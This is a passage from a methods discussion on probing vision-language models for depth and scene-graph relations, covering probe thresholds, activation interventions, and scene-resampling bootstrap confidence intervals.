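The study's threshold for success is less strict, because for each layer and layout it compares the accuracy at the best position with chance. With 200 test diagrams, the accuracy of a guessing probe has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the best of 100 independent positions would reach about 59% by luck. The inflation is probably smaller here, because neighbouring positions are not independent and a probe that sometimes outputs "no answer" scores below 50%. Small margins above 50% are still weak evidence, and repeating the procedure with shuffled labels would give a fairer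 threshold. The rise in accuracy at the question tokens that name the queried nodes is more convincing, because it appears where the model would need the information.

An intervention tests whether changing the activations changes the model's answers. At every position where the probe succeeds, the diagram study replaces the hidden state with an average state, then compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing equally many random positions. In the middle and late vision layers tested, accuracy on node shape falls by 47 and 56 points more than in the random condition. For arrow direction, the difference stays between −0.6 and +1.8 points in all the layers tested. This small difference doesn't show whether the model uses the direction information, because its answers are already near chance and accuracy can't fall much further. Replacing a whole state also removes all the other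 information at that position, so even a large drop can't be attributed to the decoded property alone.

Dan makes a narrower change, swapping the depths of two objects in statements about which is closer. He estimates the direction in which hidden states move as depth increases, and edits the states along it. With edits four times the size the swap implies, the log-odds of "true" at layers 8 and 12 rise by 1.2 to 1.7 when the swap makes the statement true, and fall by 2.0 to 2.4 when it makes the statement false. At layer 12 these edits flip 7–9% of the answers, compared with 2–3% for random edits of similar size, so the answers do depend on these states, though weakly.

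A probe can read depth from layers and tokens where depth has little effect on the model's answers. By layer 20, editing the image tokens has almost no effect, yet in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, the best depth probe reads those tokens at layer 28, with an $R^2$ of 0.89. Depth is also easy to read from the objects' names, but edits there never move the answers in the intended way. A researcher who chose the layer with the highest probe score could be studying a copy of the information that no longer affects the answer.

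The edits cannot show whether the model uses an object's depth or its row in the picture, because the two have a correlation of −0.94 in these scenes. A stronger test for a scene graph would change one relation, for example from "cup on table" to "cup under table", in scenes where position and relation vary independently. Answers that depend on that relation should change, and answers about an uninvolved object, such as a book, should not.

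Better behaviour after training on graphs is weaker evidence than an intervention. In *GraphPilot*, LMDrive's driving score rose from 41.5 without graphs to 44.1 with an empty graph in the training prompts, 46.0 with the vehicles listed but no relations, and 51.8 with relations, so the relations in the training prompts helped. Schmidt and colleagues did not edit the decoded relations in the hidden states, so the slightly higher probe accuracy may accompany the better driving without causing it.

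### Intervals that resample scenes

Triplets from one scene are not independent. A missed lamp removes all of its relations at once, and a cluttered or dark scene makes every relation harder. An interval that treats triplets as separate observations is therefore too narrow. If scenes have $m$ triplets each and the correlation between two results in the same scene is $\rho$, the variance of pooled recall grows by the factor

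$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

For 200 scenes with six triplets each and a recall of 60%, treating the 1,200 triplets as independent gives a 95% interval of ±2.8 points. If recovery is correlated within scenes at $\rho=0.3$, the variance is 2.5 times as large, and the correct interval is ±4.4 points.

The scene bootstrap does not require an estimate of $\rho$. The researcher draws as many scenes as the test set contains, with replacement, keeps all the triplets of each drawn scene, and recomputes the whole metric. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. A comparison between a probe and a baseline has to use the same draws for both, so that scenes that are hard for both affect the difference less. For the depth probe and the linear reader of measurements, Dan obtains a difference of 0.060 in $R^2$, with an interval from 0.050 to 0.070. For a margin share, the researcher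 has to recompute the score, the baseline and the ceiling in every draw.

Resampling by scene rather than by statement matters more when each scene contributes many results, as in a full graph with dozens of relations. *CueClash* has at most two statements per scene, and both methods give the same intervals for the models' answers. In driving data, the resampling unit should be larger than a single scene, because consecutive frames of one route are nearly identical. *GraphPilot* lists its probe accuracies without intervals, so it is hard to judge whether the linear probe's gain of up to one point is more than noise.

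A predicate that occurs in only one test scene is missing from about 37% of the bootstrap draws, so mean recall averages over different predicates from draw to draw. Restricting it to predicates that occur in a reasonable number of scenes makes its interval easier to interpret.

The bootstrap also keeps the trained probe fixed, so it leaves out the variation from retraining the probe on other scenes or with another random seed. It also doesn't correct for choosing the best layer on the test data. When Dan chose the layer within each training fold, the answer-token probe's lead over the model's answers fell only from about 15 points to 14.4, but the drop could be much larger in a study with fewer scenes or more layers. All objects from one scene have to stay on the same side of every such split.
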